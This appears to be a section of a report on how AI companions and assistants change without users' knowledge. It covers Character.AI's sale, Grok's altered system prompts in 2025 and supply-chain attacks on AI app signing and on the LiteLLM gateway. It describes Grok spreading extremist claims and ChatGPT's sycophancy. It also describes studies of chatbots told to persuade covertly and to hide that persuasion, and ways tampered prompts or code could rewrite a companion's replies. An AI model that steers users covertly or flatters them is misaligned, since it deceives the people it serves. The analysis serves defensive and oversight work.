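The same failure could easily happen at a companion service. Chai judged its mixture of models by how long it kept users engaged, and a companion that agrees with everything might do well on that measure. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. Companions keep more of these memories than most assistants do, and fewer of their operators have expert testers who might notice that something feels off.

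### What the buyer of Character.AI would control

As of early December 2026, the court had not yet approved the sale of Character.AI to Smirks and Pangs. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had announced a hearing for 3 and 4 December, but it was moved to the following week. If the sale falls through, Immersive Holdings could buy the platform instead, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Disney would separately pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

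Most of the public argument has been about the chats. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the deal covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a Justice Department filing in which a Character.AI chatbot assures a user that it will not share their conversation without explicit permission. In the filing, the department calls the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous".

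The buyer would also decide how the characters behave after the sale. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the assets in the original $10 million bid, which include the apps, the AI models and the accounts through which the company earns advertising revenue. The new owner could retrain the models, replace them with cheaper ones, or edit the instructions behind every character. It could also publish new versions of the app. If the sale includes the secret key that signs the app, users' phones will accept those versions as they accepted the old owner's.

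Character.AI signed a contract for that first bid on 16 November. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules that would apply after the sale, and the contract required that the court's order impose no duties on the buyer that it had not agreed to. Character.AI's promises about users' consent and age checks were to lapse when the sale closed.

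The bid has since more than tripled, and the final terms may differ. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. Its statement does not mention any duty to tell users when a character changes.

The court could still add conditions. It has ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent privacy expert, to review any sale of user data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the review also covers AI-related assets and the platform's operations. The ombudsman could therefore raise the question of later changes to the characters, but only advises the judge.

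### A simulated grandmother that advertises

A new owner, or an existing one short of money, might want to add advertising. In 2024, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge published a fictional scenario as a warning about what such services could do. In it, a woman uses an invented service to talk to a simulation of her dead grandmother and finds it comforting. When her premium trial ends, the simulation starts to advertise, and suggests a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice and style.

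An operator could simply add a sentence to the system prompt instructing the model to recommend a sponsor's product when the conversation turns to food. The simulation's voice, memories and affectionate manner would stay the same, so the user might have no reason to suspect a change.

An advertisement beside the chat is easy to recognize, but a suggestion from a simulated grandmother benefits from trust that the real one earned over years. The real grandmother can no longer object to the use of her voice. The Decoder warned in 2023 that companies could exploit users' attachment to chatbots for advertising. Seewa AI used a similar attachment in emails to bring back inactive users, though the emails promoted the service itself.

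The advertising accounts included in the Character.AI sale are weaker evidence of such a plan, because they are accounts with networks that sell advertising space. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that the characters themselves would recommend products.

### When operators should tell users

Operators can have good reasons to change a service without asking users first. When OpenAI found on a Sunday that ChatGPT was encouraging users' anger and impulsive decisions, waiting for them to agree to a change would have prolonged the harm. But urgency justifies only a short delay in telling users, since a company can publish an explanation the next day.

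An operator may also fear that describing a new safety filter will help people get around it. The operator can avoid most of that risk by saying what kind of conversation the filter affects but not how it works. Replika's silence did little to prevent workarounds, which De Freitas and colleagues found users sharing soon after the update.

Character.AI has shown that a company can announce even a drastic safety change. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters and publicly called the steps "extraordinary".

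A regulator's order can force a company to change its service quickly, as the Italian order might have done at Replika. Such an order is a good reason for the change, but the company should still tell users about it. The Italian order was public, and telling users about it could have spared them from wondering whether they had caused their companions to reject them.

Cost is a weaker excuse for not telling users about a change. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. A company in that position may have to switch to a cheaper model or close, and most users would probably prefer the cheaper model. But if the operator hides the switch because subscribers might leave, it withholds information they need to decide whether to keep paying.

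The best argument against announcing every change, however small, is that operators change their services so often that users would soon stop reading the notices. Telling people which version they have can also spoil an A/B test, and notices can cause worry, as the experiment with the unchanged companion suggests.

In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people thought a companion's identity had changed more when it turned cold or stopped erotic role-play than when it lost its facial expressions. An operator could use this finding to decide which changes to highlight. It could announce changes to a companion's warmth, intimacy, memory or underlying model, and leave cosmetic ones to the release notes. It could also tell users in general terms that it runs trials, and let them see afterward which ones they were in. If Character.AI had done this in 2024, the woman with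 the Astarions could have looked up what happened on 22 June.

Users of a romantic companion or a simulation of a dead relative are owed more than notice of a change. They may want the old version back, as many Replika users did. Keeping it costs money, and an operator should not have to keep a dangerous version. But when an operator makes a change only for reasons of cost or taste, offering the old version for a while would give users time to decide whether to stay.

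## Grok's altered instructions in 2025

OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt because that was the quickest way to reduce its flattery, but a mistaken or unauthorized edit takes effect just as quickly. In 2025, three changes to the instructions of Grok, a general assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, altered what it told users. None of the changes required a new model or anything for users to install. People can use Grok in a private chat or tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network, where it replies in public.

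In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), Neumann, Pi and Singh point out that a system prompt takes precedence over what the user writes, so a user may not be able to override a bad instruction.

### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. xAI did not hide the prompt at the time, so users could find the line.

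Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that the employee who made it thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. The company did not say how long the line had been in use.

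Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". Openness let users find the line, and xAI withdrew it. But one employee had been able to add it alone, and users found it only after it had gone live.

Grok's earlier behavior did not fully return. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or added a filter. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such controls too.

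### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. The bot began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match as examples. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok sometimes apologized and then returned to South Africa.

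Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it lasted several hours and that someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May it announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. By then it had restored the earlier prompt.

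xAI never published the altered prompt. Grok itself produced a text that it presented as the new instruction, which AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces with a warning that Grok may have invented it. In that text, Grok is to treat the "white genocide" narrative as real and reflect it in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the strange replies, but a model can also make up a plausible explanation for behavior that users have just described to it.

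The supposed instruction also called for skepticism toward mainstream narratives. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which The Decoder suggests could have been a side effect of the instruction. xAI did not say whether the two were connected. If so, an instruction about one subject changed the model's answers about another, which its author and any reviewer might not have foreseen.

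### How someone got around the review

xAI admitted that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident". In a code review, one person proposes a change and another approves it before it goes live. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not name anyone or explain how the change got past its approval process.

The repair depends on how the change was made. If an employee could write directly to the live prompt, xAI would have to remove that access so that the server accepted only approved text. If the employee could approve their own edit, the software should require a second person's approval. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, adding more reviewers might not help much. Attackers with stolen employee accounts can get around even a sound approval rule.

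The employee in February had also acted without a colleague's approval. Either xAI had no working review process in February, or someone bypassed it twice in three months.

Critics suspected that Musk was behind the May change, since he often makes similar claims about South Africa. xAI has not identified the person responsible, and the public evidence does not show whether it was Musk. A review process would do little to stop an owner, since a reviewer who refuses an order may lose their job.

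### July: old instructions return

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok was now to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Under another line, Grok was to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users noticed this line and accused xAI of pushing Grok to the right.

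At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the software that handles requests before the model receives them. Grok's X account then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still use Grok in private chats.

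xAI's account describes a faulty update rather than an employee acting without permission, so the July episode was probably not tampering. Users had no way to tell the difference. In May and in July alike, the same bot suddenly began to post extremist material, and they had to wait for xAI to explain why.

Some people doubted that a few lines could have done this alone. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small edit to the prompt would not push other companies' models into racism. His objection is reasonable, because a prompt can only bring out behavior that the model's training allows. An edit is therefore more dangerous on a model with few restrictions, and some companion services choose such models to offer "uncensored" conversation.

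### Testing xAI's three remedies

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code along with a history of every change. This helped outsiders follow the company's deliberate edits. Neumann and colleagues used the history to show that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July.

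But the prompts xAI published did not include the instructions it blamed for the July posts. One of those instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He had earlier guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness caused the posts. If xAI's explanation is right, he had studied the wrong text, because the relevant text was not public.

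The mismatch was possible because the file on GitHub is a copy. Willison noted that xAI updated it by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live. Even an accurate copy can be incomplete. Grok's published prompt is a template, with passages that the server includes only when features such as search or memory are on. Other software can add text afterward, as the upstream code did in July. Proving which prompt a server is running requires other methods.

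AI Futures Project argues that ordinary law would discourage a company from publishing a false prompt, because regulators and investors punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. It also wants legal protection for employees who report such a lie. These measures would do more to deter deliberate deception than to prevent accidental failures to update the published prompt, and xAI could have made the July mistake without intending to mislead the public.

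xAI has not published how its promised checks on staff work, so they are hard to assess. Even if they were in place, they would not necessarily have prevented the July episode, because a reviewer who reads only proposed edits to the prompt will miss old text that a code update brings back. Catching such text would require inspecting the complete instructions that reach the model, or testing the model's replies after every update to the surrounding software.

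xAI's round-the-clock monitoring worked poorly in its first public test. Less than two months after xAI promised the monitoring, the faulty update stayed live for 16 hours, apparently longer than the problem in May had lasted. xAI said it noticed the undesired replies on the morning of 8 July, and by then the update had been running all night. The worst replies may not have appeared immediately, but xAI still didn't disable the bot until that afternoon.

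### The published prompts in 2026

xAI has not kept the published prompts current. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, listed 18 November 2025 as the last update to its collection of Grok prompts. It had updated several of its other projects that same September. In the meantime it had released new models, including Grok 4.6 in August, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes as its flagship. The running prompts could in theory have stayed the same for ten months, but xAI had edited them several times in one week of July 2025.

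The collection was fairly broad while xAI maintained it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts there for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. In 2026, Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat service. Anthropic's published versions are incomplete too, since they omit descriptions of the tools the model can use.

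Grok's behavior also changed without explanation while the collection was still active. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked it to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, its answers on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Between 8 and 11 November, almost all of them were between 70 and 75. Over the same period, answers through the API, which developers use to reach a model from their own software, continued to average 25.

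Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's prompts on 7 November, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the change. xAI may instead have switched web users to another model, Grok 4 Fast, which scored 70 through the API later that month, close to the new web score.

### What a subtle edit could do to a companion

Text like this defines most of a companion's character, so one edit to an operator's shared prompt could make all of its companions colder or more possessive. The edit could also target one subject, with a line such as "express mild doubt when the user praises a friend".

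Users would find such an edit much harder to notice than Grok's. Grok brought up South Africa in public replies to questions about baseball, so strangers could compare the replies and reporters could collect them, whereas companion chats are private. If a companion expressed doubt about a user's friend, the remark would also fit the conversation, and the user might take it as a sign of care.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested hidden steering with a shopping chatbot that promoted sponsored products. The study scored participants on how accurately they identified those products, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average was about 18% when the chatbot only tried to persuade, and 9.5% when it was also instructed to hide its persuasion. Most of the low scores came from people who had not noticed any bias.

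An edit that escapes notice may also have little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a study of 3,160 chatbot users, some of whom spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. This is reassuring about covert political persuasion, but less so about companions, whose users may trust them more and discuss friends or family with them every day. Turning someone against a friend might also be easier than changing their politics.

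Character.AI's users could not prove in 2024 that anything had changed, but a statistical test can detect a changed prompt from replies alone. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) collect replies to the same questions before and after a suspected edit and convert each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. They measure how far apart the two sets are, then shuffle the replies between the sets many times to see how often chance produces a gap that large. If this happens less than 5% of the time, they conclude that something has changed.

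Researchers tested a method for detecting prompt changes on Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The method classified all 50 comparisons correctly, including 13 in which the prompt had stayed the same. But even a typing error in a prompt can trigger it, so a person still has to judge whether the change matters. On a companion, the repeated questions would also enter its memory and affect later replies, so a tester would need fresh accounts with identical personas.

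Operators could reduce the need for such investigation by showing users what they change. Of the 109 AI users Neumann and colleagues surveyed, 89% wanted some openness about system prompts, and 55% wanted to see the information when the system was updated. They were least comfortable with instructions that give an AI a role or identity, as a companion's persona does. An operator could publish the instructions that all its companions share and show each user a private history of changes to their own companion, since a persona may contain details about the user's life. The server that assembles the prompt would have to generate that history automatically, or the history could fall out of date as xAI's did.

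## Tampered apps on users' devices in 2026

A user's device can verify an app's signature before installing it, but it can't check whether someone has edited a prompt on a server. In March and May 2026, malware came close to the secret keys that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, but OpenAI found no altered software. In October, an attacker delivered an altered version of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code to as many as 5,000 people.

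These cases involve general AI products, not companion services. Companion operators sign and deliver their apps in much the same way, so their apps share these weaknesses, although attackers' aims might differ. Someone who altered a companion app could read every conversation on the device or change the companion's replies before the user saw them.

### How a device checks an update

ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divides a software update into seven steps. The developer builds and signs the new version, then publishes it. An updater on the user's device checks for a new version, downloads it, verifies it and installs it. Finally, the device records the result.

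Because the device checks the file's signature, an attacker who takes over the download server should still be unable to get an altered file installed.

Most people get companion apps from their phone's app store, which finds new versions and does much of the checking. Android also refuses an update unless it was signed with the same key as the installed app, so a doctored copy cannot simply replace the real one. A first installation is riskier because the phone has no earlier copy to compare it with. The Android users whom Chattee's developer told to install the app from outside the store faced this risk.

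Mac developers can distribute apps from their own websites. Apple gives each developer a certificate that ties the developer's name to a public key, and the developer signs apps with the matching secret key. The developer then sends the signed app to Apple for notarization, an automated check for malware. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app that has not passed this check, but the user can override the block.

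A valid signature does not rule out every attack on an updater. Doyensec's *Building a Secure Electron Auto-Updater* (2026) lists threats that the operating system's checks leave open in desktop apps made with Electron, a toolkit for building programs out of web pages. For example, an attacker could offer a validly signed older version with a known flaw, or a test build that the developer signed but never meant to release. An attacker who already has access to the computer could also swap the file after the updater verifies it but before installation.

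An attacker could undo a security fix by getting a device to accept an older version of an app. For example, Oversecured found a multi-voice companion app whose chat window let other apps insert false messages. If a developer fixed such a flaw, installing the older version would bring it back, even though the developer had signed that version.

Attackers can also choose whom to target. ENISA describes how attackers in 2019 used the computer maker ASUS's update channel to send malicious updates to specific users. In a more recent attack on the text editor Notepad++, attackers redirected selected users' update requests to a server they controlled. An attacker who wanted to alter one person's companion could do the same, and other users of the app would notice nothing.

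### Withdrawing trust from a key

If a thief may have copied a signing key, the developer has to replace it and get devices to stop trusting the old one. On a Mac this means revoking the certificate, after which macOS blocks new downloads and launches of apps signed with it. That includes the developer's genuine apps, so the developer first has to release new versions signed with a new certificate.

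The replacement key also has to reach users safely. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes an August 2008 break-in at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. An attacker got into the server that Fedora used to sign its software. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the attacker had obtained the old key, they could have sent users a false replacement in the same way.

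### The malicious Axios library at OpenAI

Axios is a library of ready-made code that many programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026, a malicious version appeared as part of a wider attack on software suppliers. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated workflow used in signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran that version. The workflow had access to the certificate and the notarization credentials for the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser, and the app and command-line versions of the coding tool Codex.

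OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's publisher can move to newer code at any time. OpenAI could have pinned the component to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also had not set a minimum age for new packages, a form of cooldown, so the workflow could use a newly published package.

OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, based on the order of events in the workflow, including when the malware ran and when the certificate became available. Because the certificate is used to authenticate every Mac app the company publishes, OpenAI still treated it as stolen. It hired an outside forensics firm, signed new versions of the apps with a new certificate and worked with Apple to block further notarization under the old one.

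OpenAI also reviewed every notarization made with the old credentials and found no unexpected ones. It found no unauthorized changes to its published software. The notarization review is useful evidence because notarization goes through Apple, so a thief who used the credentials to notarize an app would have left a record outside OpenAI's systems. The review would miss a fake app that a thief had signed but never sent to Apple.

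OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April but scheduled the revocation of the old signing certificate for 8 May. Immediate revocation could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of the genuine apps, so OpenAI gave users time to update. A fake app signed with the old certificate would lack notarization, so macOS would block it by default. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate earlier if it saw any misuse.

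This was a reasonable compromise, because blocking notarization removed most of the danger at once. During that month, though, a user who overrode the warning could still have run a fake app with OpenAI's valid signature. Attackers who talk people into installing fake apps can also talk them through overriding a warning. A companion operator might be even more reluctant to revoke a certificate quickly, since its users could suddenly be unable to open their companion.

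### Malware on two OpenAI employees' computers

On 13 May, five days after that deadline, OpenAI reported another incident in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware in a package from TanStack, a common open-source library, had reached two employees' computers as part of a broader attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The attackers then got into some of the source code repositories that those employees could open and copied a limited number of credentials.

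Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows products and, according to another passage in the same report, Android. OpenAI does not say whether the certificates were among the credentials the attackers copied, but it replaced them all as a precaution. As in April, it found no altered software, no access to user data and no malware signed in its name.

Only Mac users had to do anything, and they had until 12 June. OpenAI delayed the revocation for the same reason as before. According to the version numbers in its two reports, the last Mac apps signed with the outgoing certificate were newer than the first ones signed with the replacement introduced in April, so OpenAI was apparently now retiring that replacement.

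In April, after the Axios incident, OpenAI had decided to require a minimum age for new packages and to check where they came from. It was introducing these controls in phases, and the two employees' computers did not have them yet. OpenAI says the controls would have prevented the download.

Within about five weeks, Mac users received two urgent requests to update. Such requests give attackers a good pretext for sending a fake app, and both times OpenAI warned users not to install updates from emails, messages, advertisements or other companies' download sites. A fake notice about a companion app could be even more persuasive, for example if it warned that the user's companion would lose its memories unless they installed a new version today.

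### The altered Claude Code extension

At OpenAI, malware got near the signing keys, but no altered software is known to have reached users. In October 2026, however, an attacker who had no release signing keys delivered altered software. The attacker targeted Cursor, an AI coding tool with a marketplace where users download extensions, including Anthropic's extension for Claude Code.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it. The key gave read-only access to records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A few of those records contained other credentials that nobody had removed.

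The attacker, who had started with a key that could only read old data, used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of these gave write access to the cache, a store of ready copies from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions, so the attacker could now change what users installed. On 29 October the attacker put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly into the cache.

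The altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says up to 5,000 people may have received it. That is the number who requested the affected copies that day, so the attacker may have been able to control far fewer computers.

The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) quotes Jenn Gile, a cofounder of the security group OpenSourceMalware, as saying that the attacker had inserted 66 lines before the genuine code. The extension had its usual name and a plausible version number. The genuine code was still there, so Claude Code would probably have appeared to work as usual.

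The added lines collected details about the computer and its user, and tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in remotely. They also collected the names, but not the contents, of settings that looked likely to hold passwords or keys. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the remote login failed on most computers because the malicious code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The malicious code still left behind the attacker's login key and small programs that kept running on their own, so uninstalling the extension was not always enough.

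Gile said that anyone who had set Claude Code to update automatically could have installed the altered version. Someone who updated by hand once a week would most likely have missed the 11-hour window, but would also get genuine security fixes later.

The malware never appeared on Open VSX, the public collection from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. According to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, Microsoft said that its own extension marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, were unaffected. Anthropic said its systems had not been broken into. Cursor says the attacker never reached the separate system it uses to release its app.

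The clean and altered copies therefore came from two stores that should have held the same file. Comparing the copies' hashes would have exposed the swap, but Cursor's editor installed the altered one. It either did not check a signature from outside the cache or did not check it well enough. Users had little chance of noticing, since they had downloaded the right extension from their tool's official marketplace.

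Cursor first announced that one version, 2.1.313, had been altered and said there was no evidence that others were affected. It later added 2.1.312. People who had installed 2.1.312 and read only the first notice could have wrongly concluded they were safe. An operator announcing tampering in a companion app would face the same difficulty, because it has to warn users before it knows everything the attacker changed.

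### Web pages that load new code at every visit

Many people talk to AI companions in a browser. The browser fetches the page's code from the server when the user opens the page, so the user has no installed version to keep and usually no developer's signature to check. The page may also load code from other companies, such as analytics providers.

Optimizely, one of those companies, makes software that lets a website show different versions of a page to different visitors and see which works better. *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the software delivered malicious code for about 16 hours on at least 178 sites, including those of the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC. The attacker had exploited a flaw in a feature that lets Optimizely's customers add their own code.

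The attacker changed the code several times that day. At first it replaced cryptocurrency addresses that visitors copied, so that their payments would go to the attacker. Later versions collected payment card details, then browser cookies and screenshots of the page. Finally, the attacker added tools that tried to install malware on older iPhones. Two people who visited the same site a few hours apart could have received different attacks without agreeing to an update.

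A repair to a web page spreads just as quickly, because visitors receive the clean code the next time they load the page. Cursor's users, by contrast, had to clean their own computers. Reloading the page does not, however, remove malware from any iPhone that the later versions infected.

Besides stealing, code like this could change what a user reads on a companion's chat page, because a script running in a page can normally read and rewrite its text. As with the false messages in the flawed Android app, the attacker would not need to change anything on the operator's servers. The code could also target only certain users, which would make it hard for the operator to reproduce their complaints.

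Website developers can list the hash of an outside script in the page, and the browser will then refuse a script that does not match. This works well for code that rarely changes, but poorly for a tool like Optimizely, which tests changes to what visitors see, because each new experiment could alter the script. A companion operator can avoid the problem by running experiments on its own server and not loading other companies' scripts on its chat page.

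### The Update Framework

In 2010, Samuel and colleagues found that the update systems they examined had little or no defense against a stolen key. One key's signature was enough to approve a file. They designed an alternative called The Update Framework, which developers have maintained and extended since. Google's experimental operating system Fuchsia uses a modified form of it, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

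The Update Framework divides the work of approving an update among four roles, each with its own keys. A role can require a minimum number of its keys to sign, which is called a threshold. The roles sign small files that describe the app, not the app itself. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that each of these files has an expiry date.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be | What a thief could do with enough of this role's keys, but no others |
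|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys each role may use, and each role's threshold | Offline | Appoint new keys for every role and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Offline | Approve a malicious file, though devices will not accept it until the snapshot and timestamp files also point to it |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every list of approved files | Preferably offline | Very little without the timestamp key |
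| Timestamp | The hash of the newest snapshot file | Online, since it signs automatically and often | Hide new updates until the snapshot file expires |

The device first downloads the timestamp file, which is small and expires soon. If that file points to a new snapshot file, the device downloads the snapshot and then the new list of approved files. It downloads the app last and checks the app's hash and size against the list before installing anything. It also stores the version numbers it has seen and rejects lower ones.

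The expiry dates expose an attack that a signature cannot detect. An attacker who controls the connection can keep sending old, properly signed files so that the device never receives notice of a security fix. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a freeze attack. The attacker can still block the update, but once the timestamp file expires, the device can detect the problem and warn the user.

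### An example with one stolen key

Suppose a companion operator uses this system for its desktop app. Three employees each hold one targets key on a computer that stays offline, and two of them must sign every list of approved files. The timestamp file expires after one day and the snapshot file after seven. The app's current version is 41. A thief copies one employee's key and takes control of the connection between the download server and the users.

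The thief builds a version 42 that copies every conversation to another server, writes a new list containing its hash, and signs the list with the stolen key. In an ordinary system with one key, every device that checked for updates would then install the altered app. Here the device requires two valid signatures and finds only one, so it rejects the list. Signing the list twice with the same key does not help, because the device counts each key only once.

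If the thief instead sent the altered app with the genuine list for version 41, the app's hash would not match the one on the list. Offering version 38, which has a known flaw, would fail too, because the device has already seen version 41. The thief could hide any newer version, but only for a day, until the timestamp file expired.

If the thief had stolen the timestamp key instead, they could hide updates for longer by signing new timestamp files, but only for up to seven days, because they could not renew the snapshot file. They still could not get the altered app installed.

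To recover from a stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that no longer includes it. Devices accept the new file because they already trust the root keys, which the app contained from the start. Fedora had no separate root key in 2008, so it had to use the key it no longer trusted to announce the replacement.

A threshold helps most when a thief has to steal each key separately. If each key independently had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, a system with one key would fail in 2% of years. A system that needs two out of three keys would fail in about 0.12%, roughly 17 times less often. If all three keys were in one folder, a thief could defeat the system by stealing that folder, and the risk would be 2% again.

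### Which attacks the framework would have stopped

The framework would most likely have stopped the altered Claude Code extension, because it treats servers like the cache, which the attacker could write to, as untrusted. If Anthropic or Open VSX had signed the list of approved extensions with keys kept offline, the altered copies would not have matched the list, and Cursor's editor would have rejected them. An ordinary signature from Anthropic would also have been enough if the editor had checked it. But if the marketplace had kept its signing key online beside the cache, the same stolen credential might have given the attacker access to both.

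The framework would not have prevented the malicious Axios version from running inside OpenAI's signing workflow. Its design does not cover a developer's internal processes, which Samuel and colleagues assume are secure. If the attacker had stolen the certificate, a threshold could have kept existing users' updaters from accepting a false update. But OpenAI was mainly worried about someone distributing a fake app as a new download, and the framework does not protect a first installation, because a fake app would contain the attacker's own root keys.

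The TanStack incident resembles the example of several keys in one folder. OpenAI kept certificates for at least three operating systems in repositories that two employees could open from their everyday computers. Adding more keys would have helped little unless OpenAI had also moved some of them elsewhere.

An attacker may be able to misuse a signing key without copying it. In 2008, an attacker got Red Hat's system to sign malicious versions of a widely used login program. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because extracting it from its special hardware required physical access. But the result for users was the same as if the attacker had held the key, and Samuel and colleagues treat the two situations as equivalent. The same applies when a release pipeline automatically signs malware.

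The framework would have done nothing about Optimizely, because browsers do not use it to check the scripts in a page.

A companion operator cannot add its own thresholds to phone updates, because app stores control how phones receive them. It could add them to updates for a desktop app or a companion robot. ENISA notes that a simpler arrangement, with a single working key, is common in embedded systems, the kind of small built-in computer that such a robot has.

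An operator could also use the framework on its own servers. It works with any file, including plain text, so each server could reject a system prompt that two people had not signed. This would stop an employee from changing the prompt alone, as one did at xAI in February 2025, unless the employee could also switch off the check. Developers can sign model weights in a similar way. These checks would not restrain the operator, which would hold all the keys.

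## LiteLLM's two tampered updates and the timing of patches

Companion operators install updates as well as publish them, because other people write much of the software on their servers. In March and October 2026, attackers put malware that stole passwords and keys into new versions of LiteLLM, a free gateway for AI models. Nobody has reported that the malware altered a conversation or that a companion operator installed it, but an attacker who controls a gateway could rewrite all of a companion's replies.

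The attacks also complicate the usual advice to update at once. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) relayed advice to install LiteLLM's patch immediately. Six days later, the newest version of LiteLLM contained malware.

### What a gateway can read and change

LiteLLM lets an app reach more than 100 model providers through one common format. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) explains that companies use it to keep their providers' access keys in one place, limit spending and filter messages. Shriki works for the cloud security company Wiz, which finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. BerriAI, the company that makes LiteLLM, is also called LiteLLM.

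In a companion service, the persona, the relevant memories, the user's messages and the replies would pass through the gateway as readable text. Someone who controls the gateway can therefore copy conversations, add a line to the persona on its way to the model, or replace a sentence in the reply. The stored persona, the system prompt and the model would stay the same, so an operator who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

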